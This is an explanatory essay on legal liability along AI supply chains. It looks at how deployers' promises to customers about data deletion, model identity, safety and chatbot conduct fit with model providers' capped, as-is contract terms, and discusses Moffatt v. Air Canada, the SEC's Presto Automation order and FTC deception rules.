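# Who Answers for a Deployer's Promises About Its AI Model Provider

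## The companies behind an AI product and the promises they pass on

Most companies that sell an AI product did not train its model. They pay to use one from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains models and offers them to others. Often they reach it through a host, a cloud company that sells access to models it did not train. The seller still has to tell its customers what happens to their data, which model the product uses, how safe the product is and how it will behave. Much of this depends on companies that the customer has no contract with and that the seller cannot inspect. If one of these statements is false or becomes false, contract law, the rules against deceiving customers, and statutes such as the EU's AI Act all affect who bears the loss.

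### One prompt on its way through the chain

For example, an online furniture shop might subscribe to a customer-service assistant that a small software company built on a rented model. A shopper types "Where is my sofa?" and adds an order number and a home address.

The shop's website sends the shopper's message to the software company's servers. This company is the deployer, meaning that it offers customers a product built on another company's model. Its staff can read and store the message. Its software also adds to the message, because the question alone would get a useless answer. The software looks up the order, attaches the record and puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before everything else ("Answer only questions about orders. Never promise a refund."). The shopper doesn't see these additions, and the shop may not see them either.

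The bundle then goes to the host. Unless the host uses special hardware that shields a computation from its operator, the text has to be readable on the machine where the model runs, so the host can see and keep it. Only contracts, settings and the law limit what the host does with it. Whether the model provider also gets the text depends on the arrangement between the two companies, and the shopper cannot tell which arrangement is in place. Some hosts run a copy of the model on their own machines and don't send the prompt on. Others forward the request to the model provider, which can then see and store as much as the host can.

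The model provider shapes the answer even if its staff never see the question, because it trained the model and may place its own instructions above the deployer's. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) explain that the model provider's instructions outrank the deployer's, the deployer's outrank the user's, and most parties see only what they wrote themselves. They tested six commercial models using 50 descriptions of demographic groups. When they moved the same fact about a person from the user's message into the system prompt, all six models described the groups with more bias, and the models' rankings of who should get scarce resources could also shift. The shopper's treatment can therefore depend on an instruction that neither the shopper nor the shop knows about.

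Before the answer reaches the shopper, the host or the deployer may have a second model screen it. The deployer can log, cut or replace the answer. The shopper sees a short paragraph under the furniture shop's logo.

### The roles, and a word with two meanings

Real chains have more members than this. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies and users. One company can fill several roles. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trains its own models, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) also lists it as a customer for OpenAI's models, which it accessed through a licence from Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft is the host in that relationship. A company that sells access in this way without running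 a large cloud is usually called a reseller, and some resellers have no permission from the model provider. "Upstream" means closer to the model provider.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines "deployer" differently, as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. In the example, that is the furniture shop. The software company would usually count as a "provider", and more exactly as a "downstream provider", because it builds a system around a model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the Act's wording unhelpful and keep "deployer" for the company in the middle, which adapts a model to a particular use. The Act attaches duties to these labels, so a contract that uses them differently can assign a duty to the wrong company.

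### Four kinds of promise

A deployer that promises "Your customers' messages never train anyone's AI, and our suppliers delete them after 30 days" can check only its own part of that promise. It can read its own logs, confirm the settings on its account with the host and keep a copy of the host's terms. It cannot inspect the host's disks, and testing the assistant won't help, because a model gives the same answer whether or not anyone kept the question. The host's contract is also weak evidence of what it does with the data. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that providers of AI services tend to describe themselves in their contracts as mere processors of the customer's data, even where they use that data to improve their own services.

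A deployer has a little more evidence for a promise about which model it uses, such as "The assistant runs on the newest model from such-and-such a company." The host's reply includes a model name, the invoice lists a price, and the deployer can send test questions and compare the answers with what the named model usually produces. But the host's software writes the name in the reply, and comparing answers shows only how likely it is that the named model produced them. There may also be no single model to name, because deployed systems can route a question to one of several models or add a screening model at the end. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the components behind 15 families of models from their makers' technical reports and found such run-time helpers documented for only four.

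"The assistant is safe for shoppers of all ages" is harder to verify, because the deployer can test the finished assistant and still not know what risks came with the model. The deployer did not choose the training data, and the model provider's safety tests covered the model without this system prompt, order database or group of shoppers. Cobbe and colleagues warn that guarantees for separate components may not hold once they are combined. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can stay unknown to the company that ends up responsible for it: a supplier may know of the risk and keep quiet for commercial reasons, the supplier may not know of it, or the risk may exist only in the combination, so that no supplier could have found it alone.

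The fourth kind of promise concerns conduct: "The assistant will discuss only your orders and will never invent a discount." This is the easiest kind for a deployer to check, because it can write a thousand awkward questions and run them both before launch and regularly afterwards. But the results apply only to the version tested. Model providers update their models regularly, and Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, point out that an upstream update can break a downstream product and that the downstream company may be unable to undo the effect. They treat each component as a function of the components it draws on, and call control "dispersed" when those inputs can change in a way that leaves the company unable to restore the old behaviour by changing its own function. In that case, the software company can keep rewriting its system prompt and still not get the earlier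 behaviour back, so its remaining choice is to change supplier.

### False statements, broken promises and breached duties

Suppose the software company told the shop in January that its suppliers delete messages after 30 days, but messages from April are still on a server in June. The shop's position depends on why they weren't deleted.

If the suppliers never deleted anything, the January sentence was false when the shop heard it. Such a sentence is a representation, a statement of fact that another party may rely on when deciding whether to buy or use something. The wrong is misleading the buyer, and a regulator may act on it even if the buyer does not sue.

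The suppliers may have deleted messages in January but stopped in April. The deployer's statement was true when the deployer made it, so a complaint that it was false will fail unless the deployer kept repeating it after the suppliers stopped. The shop needs a warranty, which is a contractual promise that a fact is or will be true. A breach of warranty gives the shop a claim even if nobody was at fault. If the deployer warranted deletion for the whole term of the contract, it is in breach from April, even though it changed nothing itself and may not have known that the suppliers had stopped.

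A company can breach a legal duty without having made any promise. Data-protection law, for example, limits how long a company may keep personal data, including home addresses. Which company owes the duty depends on its legal role. Cobbe and colleagues expect European law to treat the customer of an AI service as the "controller", which carries the main responsibility, and the provider as a "processor", which follows the customer's instructions. They object that this reverses the real relationship, because the provider designs and runs the service and sets the terms, often on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

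One set of facts can support all three complaints, and the courts attach different tests and remedies to each. Three more contract terms determine who pays whom and how much. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, such as a lawsuit by the shopper whose address leaked. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over twelve months. A flow-down requires a supplier to impose the same obligation on its own suppliers. Without a flow-down, the deployer has promised the shop 30 days, but the host may have promised the deployer 90 days or nothing.

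### How far a company can see

A deployer can demand a flow-down only from suppliers it knows about. Cobbe and colleagues call the point beyond which a company cannot see the rest of its supply chain the accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those companies deal with, but past that second step it may have no way of knowing who is there or where the data goes. The horizon also limits what suppliers know about how their products are used. A model provider knows how it built the model but has little idea that a furniture shop's customers are typing their addresses into it. A risk assessment requires knowing both how the model was built and how it is used, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both to do one reliably.

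Hopkins and colleagues represent the same idea as a graph. Each component is a point, with an arrow running from it to anything built from it, and a company knows the graph only up to *m* steps back. Any interaction between components further back is hidden. For example, two suppliers that look independent may have used the same flawed dataset.

Finding how large *m* would have to be takes measurement, and the *Model Maps* study gives the best figures so far. Hong and colleagues recorded by hand 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and AI services, and found some of them nine steps back from the finished model. Each step links technical components, often inside one organisation, so the number of steps is not the number of companies. But the count is too low, because the researchers stopped whenever they reached a website, an outside AI service or another large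 model. In 14 of the 15 maps, some sources were unnamed. The map for OLMo 3, whose makers describe it as fully open, has 681 components, while the map for OpenAI's GPT-4 has 38, in large part because OpenAI published so little.

OLMo 3 also shows that even a careful company may not see everything its model depends on. Its makers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because they found the Llama licence too restrictive. But one of their training stages used prompts from a public dataset, and some of those prompts came from a second dataset, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. If the makers had told a customer that they had built nothing on Llama, they would have been sincere but arguably wrong. Whether this use breached the licence is a separate question, and Hong and colleagues call it only a potential violation.

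Licences are a good test of whether terms get passed downstream, because they are about the easiest obligation to copy, taking only one line in a model's description. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. From one generation of adapted models to the next, licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, at times contrary to the upstream model's terms. Documentation also shrank, and a third of the models had none. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports a licence-compliance risk for 55% of 908,449 models, and licence drift at 8% of the links where one developer had fine-tuned another's model. Hobbyists upload many of the models on such sites, and most will never be sold, so these percentages don't estimate the error rate in commercial products, but they do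 show that terms get lost even when they are easy to pass on.

A small share of the companies have most of the connections. Cen and colleagues searched month by month for news, press releases and company blogs about 36 model providers, and used a language model to extract the relationships they described. They identified about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. The best-connected tenth of companies had 80% of the established ties between companies, and 85% of those concerning models. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections.

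The method somewhat exaggerates this concentration, because starting every search from one of the 36 makes the network look centred on them. It also counts reported ties equally, so a pilot project announced in a press release counts as much as a billion-dollar contract. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would show even more concentration, which seems likely. Their finding that concentration is rising deserves more caution. The top tenth's share trended upwards, but so did the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same overall score, which suggests that ties are spreading out in absolute terms as newcomers arrive.

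The structure of this network usually leaves the furniture shop's supplier little room to negotiate. A large provider has many customers and depends very little on any one of them, while each of them may depend on the provider for its whole product. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers therefore use standard contracts, at least for smaller clients, in which they reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will and disclaim responsibility for what happens through its use. A small deployer that asks for a warranty, an audit or a flow-down will probably be referred to the standard terms.

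## Standard contracts: what a deployer promises and what it can recover

A deployer that accepts the standard terms gets very few promises about the model itself. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic warrants that it has authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. It supplies everything else "as is", meaning without a promise that it works, and expressly declines to promise that the model's outputs are accurate. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, which hosts many companies' models, gives no warranty in its customer agreement.

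OpenAI offered more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement. It warranted that its services would match its documentation in all material respects, so a deployer had a claim if a documented feature didn't work. But the agreement made the customer solely responsible for checking outputs for accuracy. A newer version took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same wording on indirect losses and termination from the newer version, and its automated summary gives the same cap on damages.

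The terms on data are firmer. Anthropic agrees not to train models on what its business customers send and receive. OpenAI agreed not to use such content to improve its services without the customer's consent, and AWS agrees not to access or use it except to run the service or obey the law. These are contractual promises, even though the clauses don't use the word "warranty", so the deployer has a claim if the supplier breaks them. The software company in the furniture example therefore has a contract to support telling the shop "our supplier doesn't train on your messages", but no similar commitment from the supplier to support "the assistant will never invent a discount".

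### Who pays whom

All three companies cap what a deployer can recover at twelve months' fees. AWS counts only the fees for the service that caused the loss, so what a deployer spends on storage doesn't raise its cap for a fault in the model service. All three also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifted that exclusion for breaches of confidentiality and of its published security measures, but the twelve-month cap still applied to those breaches unless OpenAI had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

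The law restricts these caps only in narrow cases. California law governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with most customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but it left parties free to cap damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

The main exception to the caps is the indemnity for intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI both agree to defend a business customer, without a cap, against claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property rights. This doesn't cover a claim by a shopper whose address leaked, and it has exclusions even in copyright cases. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the protection for outputs if it ignored a safety or filtering feature, modified the output, or combined it with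 another company's products. Anthropic likewise excludes claims to the extent that they arise from such a combination. Since a deployer's business is to combine a model with other things, these exclusions could matter often.

The deployer also indemnifies the provider, and some of these indemnities are much wider than those it receives. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the deployer covers third-party claims related to its own application. AWS customers cover claims about any end user's use of the service and about any dispute between the customer and an end user. If a shopper sued AWS over the furniture assistant, the software company would have to pay for AWS's defence. For accounts in the EU, AWS gives up this protection where its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the data its customers supplied and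 about uses that break its policies. None of the three providers caps what the deployer owes under these indemnities.

Anthropic also requires deployers to tell users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them independently. A deployer that advertises reliable answers must therefore give a warning that is hard to reconcile with its advertising. OpenAI's terms for agents (models that take actions such as sending emails or buying things) make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does on the customer's behalf.

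Some customers try to get firmer promises by sending suppliers a questionnaire about security or data. In its customer agreement, AWS refuses to be bound by extra terms in any questionnaire that a customer requires it to complete. A deployer that passes AWS's answers on to its own customers may be repeating something AWS has not promised.

A deployer may make its customers a one-year promise that relies on a clause in its provider's contract, then lose that clause before the year ends. Anthropic can change its terms or end the contract on 30 days' notice. OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of changes that it judged material, made other changes effective on posting, and generally exempted order forms already signed by both sides. AWS's changes take effect as soon as it posts them, and it leaves customers to check its website, although it promises 12 months' notice before withdrawing a material function.

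A deployer also needs to know which company it has contracted with, because it can have claims against different companies for two models offered on the same service. On Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, Anthropic sells its models under its own terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba trained, but classes them as third-party content, for which it disclaims all warranties.

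*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found a similar allocation of risk in 14 documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by ownership, responsibility, use of data and delegation to agents. Providers generally gave users any rights the providers had in the output and made users responsible for its correctness and legality. Indemnities varied more. Replit and Cursor require users to cover a wide range of claims, while OpenAI offers some conditional protection of its own. Treude also notes that the terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however little the user was involved.

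Many of these documents are consumer terms, so the study is weaker evidence of the terms a deployer gets. For example, it quotes Anthropic's cap for individual subscribers, which is the greater of $100 or the amount paid. It also quotes OpenAI's right to use content to improve its services, which OpenAI had given up for business customers unless they agreed to it. A deployer that relies on the wrong document, or lets its staff use personal accounts, can make a false statement about training even if no supplier has changed anything.

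### What the customer can claim from the deployer

Large customers increasingly arrive with their own draft contracts. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, provides template clauses for companies buying AI products, including a warranty of performance and accuracy, a right to stay on a fixed version of the model, and targets for how often the model makes things up. It counts model providers among the supplier's subprocessors, the companies the supplier brings in to handle the customer's data. The clauses are opening positions for a negotiation. A deployer that accepts them while buying its model "as is" makes promises to its customer without matching promises from its model provider.

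A statement can also bind the deployer without appearing in a clause headed "warranty". In the United States, section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, makes a seller's promise or statement of fact about goods an express warranty if it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, whether or not the seller intends to create one. The section covers goods, and American courts disagree about whether software running on the seller's servers counts as goods. If it doesn't, the customer has to show under general contract law that the statement was a term of the deal.

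English courts ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the statement as a promise, and they consider what the speaker could have known. In *Dick Bentley Productions v Harold Smith (Motors)* (1965), a dealer said that a car had done 20,000 miles since it got a new engine, when it had done about 100,000. The Court of Appeal held the dealer to the figure because the dealer could have found out the true mileage. In *Oscar Chess v Williams* (1957), a private seller had taken a car's age from a falsified registration book, and the same court found no promise. A deployer is in the dealer's position when it describes its own logs, but is more like the private seller when it describes the host's disks. A court might still answer that a company in the AI business chose its supplier and could have asked.

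A customer that cannot prove the deployer made a promise can still claim for misrepresentation. In many American states, following section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their transactions is liable for losses caused by justified reliance on it. Under section 2(1) of England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, the deployer must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it up to the time of the contract, so the customer doesn't have to prove carelessness. A copy of the supplier's terms saved in the week of the contract would be useful evidence for the deployer.

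If the deployer was wholly innocent, the customer's usual remedy is to undo the contract. American law generally allows this where the false statement was material and the customer was justified in relying on it. English law allows it too, but a judge can award damages instead.

Most deployers try to disclaim all of this in their standard terms. In England, a business customer can challenge an exclusion in standard terms as unreasonable, and consumers have stronger protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding, and the trader cannot exclude liability for it. American federal law is narrower. Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim the implied warranties. The Act applies to physical products,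 so it covers a talking toy more readily than a website's chatbot.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of a company answering for its chatbot involved less than C$1,000. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel.

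Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, one back for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails and a screenshot from Moffatt, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

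Moffatt took the dispute, without a lawyer, to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and applied a five-part test from the Supreme Court of Canada. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

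Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information there. Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer through the link, because Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never supplied a copy of them.

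Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The award seems to be $10 short, because the two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36 but the decision uses $1,630.36.

The decision does not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but probably the first of many. Air Canada defended itself badly, and a company that produced its contract or showed a clear warning beside the chatbot might do better. The airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of the chatbot, so the case did not test what happens when another company's model wrote the false sentence. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on who built the software, because Air Canada put the answer on its own website and the customer had no reason to check it.

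### Why the customer usually cannot claim from the model provider

If the furniture shop's assistant invents a refund policy, the shopper can use the same argument against the shop. The shop then has to recover its loss from the software company, and the software company from the model provider, each under its own contract. The shop usually cannot claim directly against the model provider because of privity, the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

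Both English and American law make an exception for a contract meant to benefit an outsider. Under England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit that outsider and the parties did not intend otherwise. California's Supreme Court asks, among other things, whether benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), it held that an employee could not sue the payroll company her employer had hired to calculate her wages, because the contract's purpose was to help the employer. A furniture shop suing a model provider would face much the same objection.

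OpenAI's and AWS's agreements also rule out such claims by stating that outsiders get no rights under them, apart from a limited exception in AWS's indemnities. Anthropic's terms have no such clause, so the shop has something to argue, but the purpose is still missing. An English shop could not rely on the 1999 Act either, because Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with UK customers.

The shop has a better claim if the model provider made a promise directly to it. In *Shanklin Pier v Detel Products* (1951), a paint manufacturer told the owners of a pier that its paint would last at least seven years. The owners had their contractor buy the paint, and it lasted about three months. Although the owners had bought nothing from the manufacturer, the court found a separate contract between them, in which the manufacturer gave its promise in return for the owners choosing its paint. The shop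 could make the same argument if the model provider's sales staff told it that the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, and it chose the assistant for that reason. It might also sue for negligent misrepresentation, though a general statement on a public website is a weaker basis than an answer to the shop's own question.

The shop can avoid the problem by opening its own account with the model provider and letting the software company use it. The shop then becomes a party to the contract, and the cap is based on the shop's own fees. The software company could instead try to transfer its claim to the shop, but the standard terms restrict such transfers. Some claims don't depend on a contract. European data-protection law lets people seek compensation from companies that handle their data unlawfully, and product-liability law can hold the maker of a defective component liable.

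### When the supplier's failure excuses the deployer

When a supplier fails, a deployer can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it had good grounds for what it told the customer. That defense usually doesn't work against a warranty claim, which doesn't depend on fault.

The American case *Canadian Industrial Alcohol v. Dunbar Molasses* (1932) shows how little protection the defence may offer. Dunbar had agreed to sell about 1.5 million gallons of molasses from a named refinery. The refinery cut production, and Dunbar delivered less than a quarter of the order. New York's highest court refused to excuse Dunbar because it had neither contracted with the refinery for the supply nor shown that it had tried to. A deployer that promises 30-day deletion without checking whether its host has promised the same is in a similar position.

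A seller that did secure its supply has a better chance of being excused. According to the official commentary on section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller may be excused when a source both sides assumed would supply the goods fails, provided the seller took all due measures to make sure it would not. The seller must also give the buyer its rights against the supplier. The rule is written for goods, so a court would have to extend it to an AI service. Even then, the customer would get only the deployer's rights against the supplier, subject to the supplier's liability cap. English law is no more generous. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956), a builder was not excused when a shortage of workers caused an eight-month job to take 22 months.

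Contracts often include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its reasonable control stop it from performing. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all have one. Whether a supplier's failure qualifies depends on the wording and on what the deployer could have done about it. A deployer has a fairly good case if an outage hits every available host for an afternoon. It has a poor case if a supplier ends a service on 30 days' notice, because it accepted that risk when it signed and may have had time to switch. The clause excuses only a failure to perform, so it doesn't protect a deployer whose statement was false from the start.

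Anthropic's terms specifically allow it to suspend the service, without liability for the consequences, if one of its vendors cuts off something it needs to serve a customer. AWS can end a customer's contract immediately if AWS loses a partner whose technology it uses. A deployer that wants the same protection has to write it into its own customer contract, where the customer can see it and object.

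### A worked example

Suppose a deployer has 200 customers, each paying $50,000 a year, and pays its model provider $400,000 a year. Every contract caps liability at twelve months' fees. The deployer has warranted to all 200 customers that the provider deletes their messages after 30 days, and the provider has made the deployer the same promise. The provider then stops deleting the messages, and each customer proves a loss of at least $50,000.

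The deployer owes up to 200 × $50,000 = $10 million, a full year's revenue. It can recover at most $400,000, or 4%, and must pay the other $9.6 million itself.

The 4% is the deployer's model bill divided by its revenue. A reseller that adds little to the model and spends 60% of its revenue on it could recover up to 60% of its exposure. A company that turns cheap model access into a valuable product can recover a much smaller share, because the cap on its liability to customers rises with its prices, while the cap on its supplier's liability does not.

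Recovery could also be lower than 4%. The provider may argue that the deployer's payments to its customers are an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether. The cap also depends on timing, because it counts only fees already paid. If the provider's failure comes three months after the deployer's first bill, the deployer may have paid only $100,000, or 1% of its exposure, while its customers may have paid for the whole year in advance.

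Changing one term at a time gives these results:

| Change to the contracts | Most the deployer owes | Most it recovers | Left with the deployer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $10 million | $400,000 | $9.6 million |
| Model provider's cap rises to three years' fees | $10 million | $1.2 million | $8.8 million |
| Model provider accepts a separate $5 million cap for data breaches | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
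| Model provider gives an uncapped indemnity for data breaches | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Deployer gives its customers an uncapped indemnity, and each loses $80,000 | $16 million | $400,000 | $15.6 million |
| Deployer caps claims caused by its supplier at $2,000 per customer | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Deployer promises only what it controls | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tripling the provider's cap barely helps. Covering the whole exposure would take a cap of 25 times the annual fee, which a company paying $400,000 a year is unlikely to get. An uncapped indemnity would cover the full amount if the provider could pay, but standard indemnities cover intellectual property, not late deletion.

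The last two rows protect the deployer by moving the loss to its customers. With a $2,000 limit, a customer that lost $50,000 bears $48,000 of it. In the last row, the deployer might promise that it has chosen the 30-day setting, that its supplier's contract includes a 30-day limit, and that it will tell customers within five days of learning of a change. All of this remains true if the supplier breaches its contract, so the deployer owes nothing as long as it sends the notice. Some customers will refuse such a promise or ask for a lower price. Those who accept it at least know they are carrying the risk and can decide which messages to send.

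### The argument over caps

Model providers have a serious reason to keep their caps, which is that one fault can hit thousands of products at once. A car insurer, by contrast, can pay for crashes because its customers don't all crash on the same day. With 10,000 customers like the deployer in the example, a provider would collect $4 billion a year and, without caps, could face claims of $100 billion from a single failure. Even with the standard cap, it could lose a full year's revenue from those customers. The provider also knows little about how each product uses its model, so it cannot easily charge a hospital more than a furniture shop for the extra risk.

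The usual reply is that the company in control of a risk should pay for it. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's guide to negotiating such contracts, recommends placing risk with the party "best positioned to understand, control, and mitigate it". The guide mainly covers vendors that use AI to produce work for a client, and it acknowledges that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products. It also notes that vendors object to open-ended liability as out of proportion to their fees. As a compromise, it suggests keeping a general cap for ordinary defects and setting separate or higher caps for particular risks, such as data protection breaches.

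If responsibility follows control, different companies should answer for different promises. Only the model provider or the host can delete messages from its own servers, which is a good reason for it to give a firm warranty of deletion. The deployer designs and tests the assistant, so it has a weaker case for recovering the cost of a discount the assistant invented from either of them.

Control doesn't determine how large the cap should be. If the provider gave all 10,000 customers the separate $5 million cap from the table, one failure to delete could cost it $50 billion. Providers therefore have reason to leave such a cap out of their standard terms and offer it only to customers that pay for it. A small deployer that cannot afford it can limit its exposure by checking each statement it makes to customers against its supplier's current terms, and promising only what those terms and its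 own records support.

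## Presto Automation and Cursor: presenting a supplier's AI as one's own

A regulator can also act on a false statement about a supplier's AI. It doesn't need a contract with anyone in the chain, and the caps in those contracts don't bind it. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rules on what companies tell investors, settled a case against Presto Automation, a California restaurant-technology company.

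Presto had earned most of its money from tablets that let diners pay at the table. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with a listed shell company, and it wanted investors to see it as an AI business. Its main AI product, Presto Voice, used speech recognition to take orders at drive-throughs. Presto had no speech technology of its own that it could sell, so it licensed a system from Hi Auto shortly before announcing the merger that November.

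According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every Presto Voice unit in commercial use from November 2021 to September 2022 ran on technology that Hi Auto owned and operated. All of these units were in one customer's restaurants. In filings and press releases, Presto referred to "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology". One press release mentioned that Presto had developed the product in partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC found this inadequate because investors could not tell from it how much Presto depended on its supplier.

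### Figures that came from the supplier

Presto told investors that Presto Voice had achieved "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at that customer's restaurants. It did not disclose that Hi Auto had supplied the data for the early figures, or that Presto had not independently verified that data. An order also counted as automated if a person outside the restaurant stepped in, as long as the restaurant's own staff did not.

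Presto also claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. In a footnote, the SEC found that Presto had no adequate basis for this claim about the Hi Auto units, because it did not understand in detail what Hi Auto's system could do or how much human help it needed. Presto's executives knew that people supported the system to some extent, so they had reason to ask. The SEC did not report how many orders those people handled, and it didn't need to, because Presto lacked support for the claim whatever the number was. A deployer that advertises its model provider's accuracy figure without knowing how the provider measured it is open to the same criticism.

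Presto began using its own speech technology with new customers in September 2022, and its claims about that technology were worse. The first version only turned speech into text. Workers, mostly in the Philippines and India, then entered every order by hand. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". A more advanced version, which Presto started testing that June, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. Presto knew the truth about its own system but had partly failed to find out the truth about Hi Auto's. The SEC treated the claims about both systems as misleading to investors.

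The SEC could do so because the main provision it used, section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, requires only negligence. The provision forbids a company to obtain money by selling securities through an untrue statement of a material fact or an omission that makes its other statements misleading. Presto had received about $49.8 million from a share sale tied to the merger and raised another $9.5 million in May 2023. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate.

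Presto corrected its disclosures between October and December 2023, after it learned of the investigation. The SEC issued a cease-and-desist order, which forbids further violations, but imposed no fine. In its public summary, the SEC (2025) credited Presto's cooperation and remedial efforts. According to the order, the SEC also considered the company's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months before the order. A healthier company might face a heavier sanction. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them. The order contains no finding against Hi Auto, although the early figures were Hi Auto's.

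### What makes a statement deceptive

The SEC was protecting people who bought Presto's shares. For people who buy a company's products, the main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The customers can be businesses, and the FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive them.

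The seller must also have a reasonable basis before making a factual claim. How much evidence this takes depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of proof and what experts in the field would expect. If the seller mentions a particular kind of evidence, it must have at least that kind. A deployer that advertises "independent tests show 95% accuracy" therefore needs independent tests, not just a slide from its model provider's sales team, which shows only that the provider made the claim.

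A half-truth, such as calling a licensed system "our technology", can deceive by creating a false impression, but complete silence usually does not. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC held that a seller's failure to mention a danger was unfair but not deceptive. Unfairness requires substantial injury. To show deception, a customer who complains that a deployer never mentioned its model provider thus needs to point to something the deployer did say.

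### Repeating a manufacturer's claims

In *Porter & Dietsch, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a drugstore chain's argument that its supplier should answer for a false claim the chain had copied. A deployer that copies its supplier's false claim may be inclined to make the same argument.

Porter & Dietsch packaged and sold slimming tablets called X-11. It advertised that people could eat what they wanted and lose weight, but a leaflet in the box prescribed a diet that expert witnesses described as starvation or semi-starvation. Pay'n Save, a drugstore chain, ran these advertisements under its own name in a joint advertising programme. It had no part in writing them, and the record contained no evidence that it knew they were false.

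The court still held Pay'n Save liable. Section 12 of the FTC Act forbids anyone to disseminate a false advertisement for certain products, and the judges noted that Congress had not required knowledge or exempted companies that pass on an advertisement unwittingly. The FTC had also concluded that Pay'n Save would have spotted the problem if it had compared the advertisements with the leaflet. The court agreed but did not rely on this, because liability under section 12 is strict.

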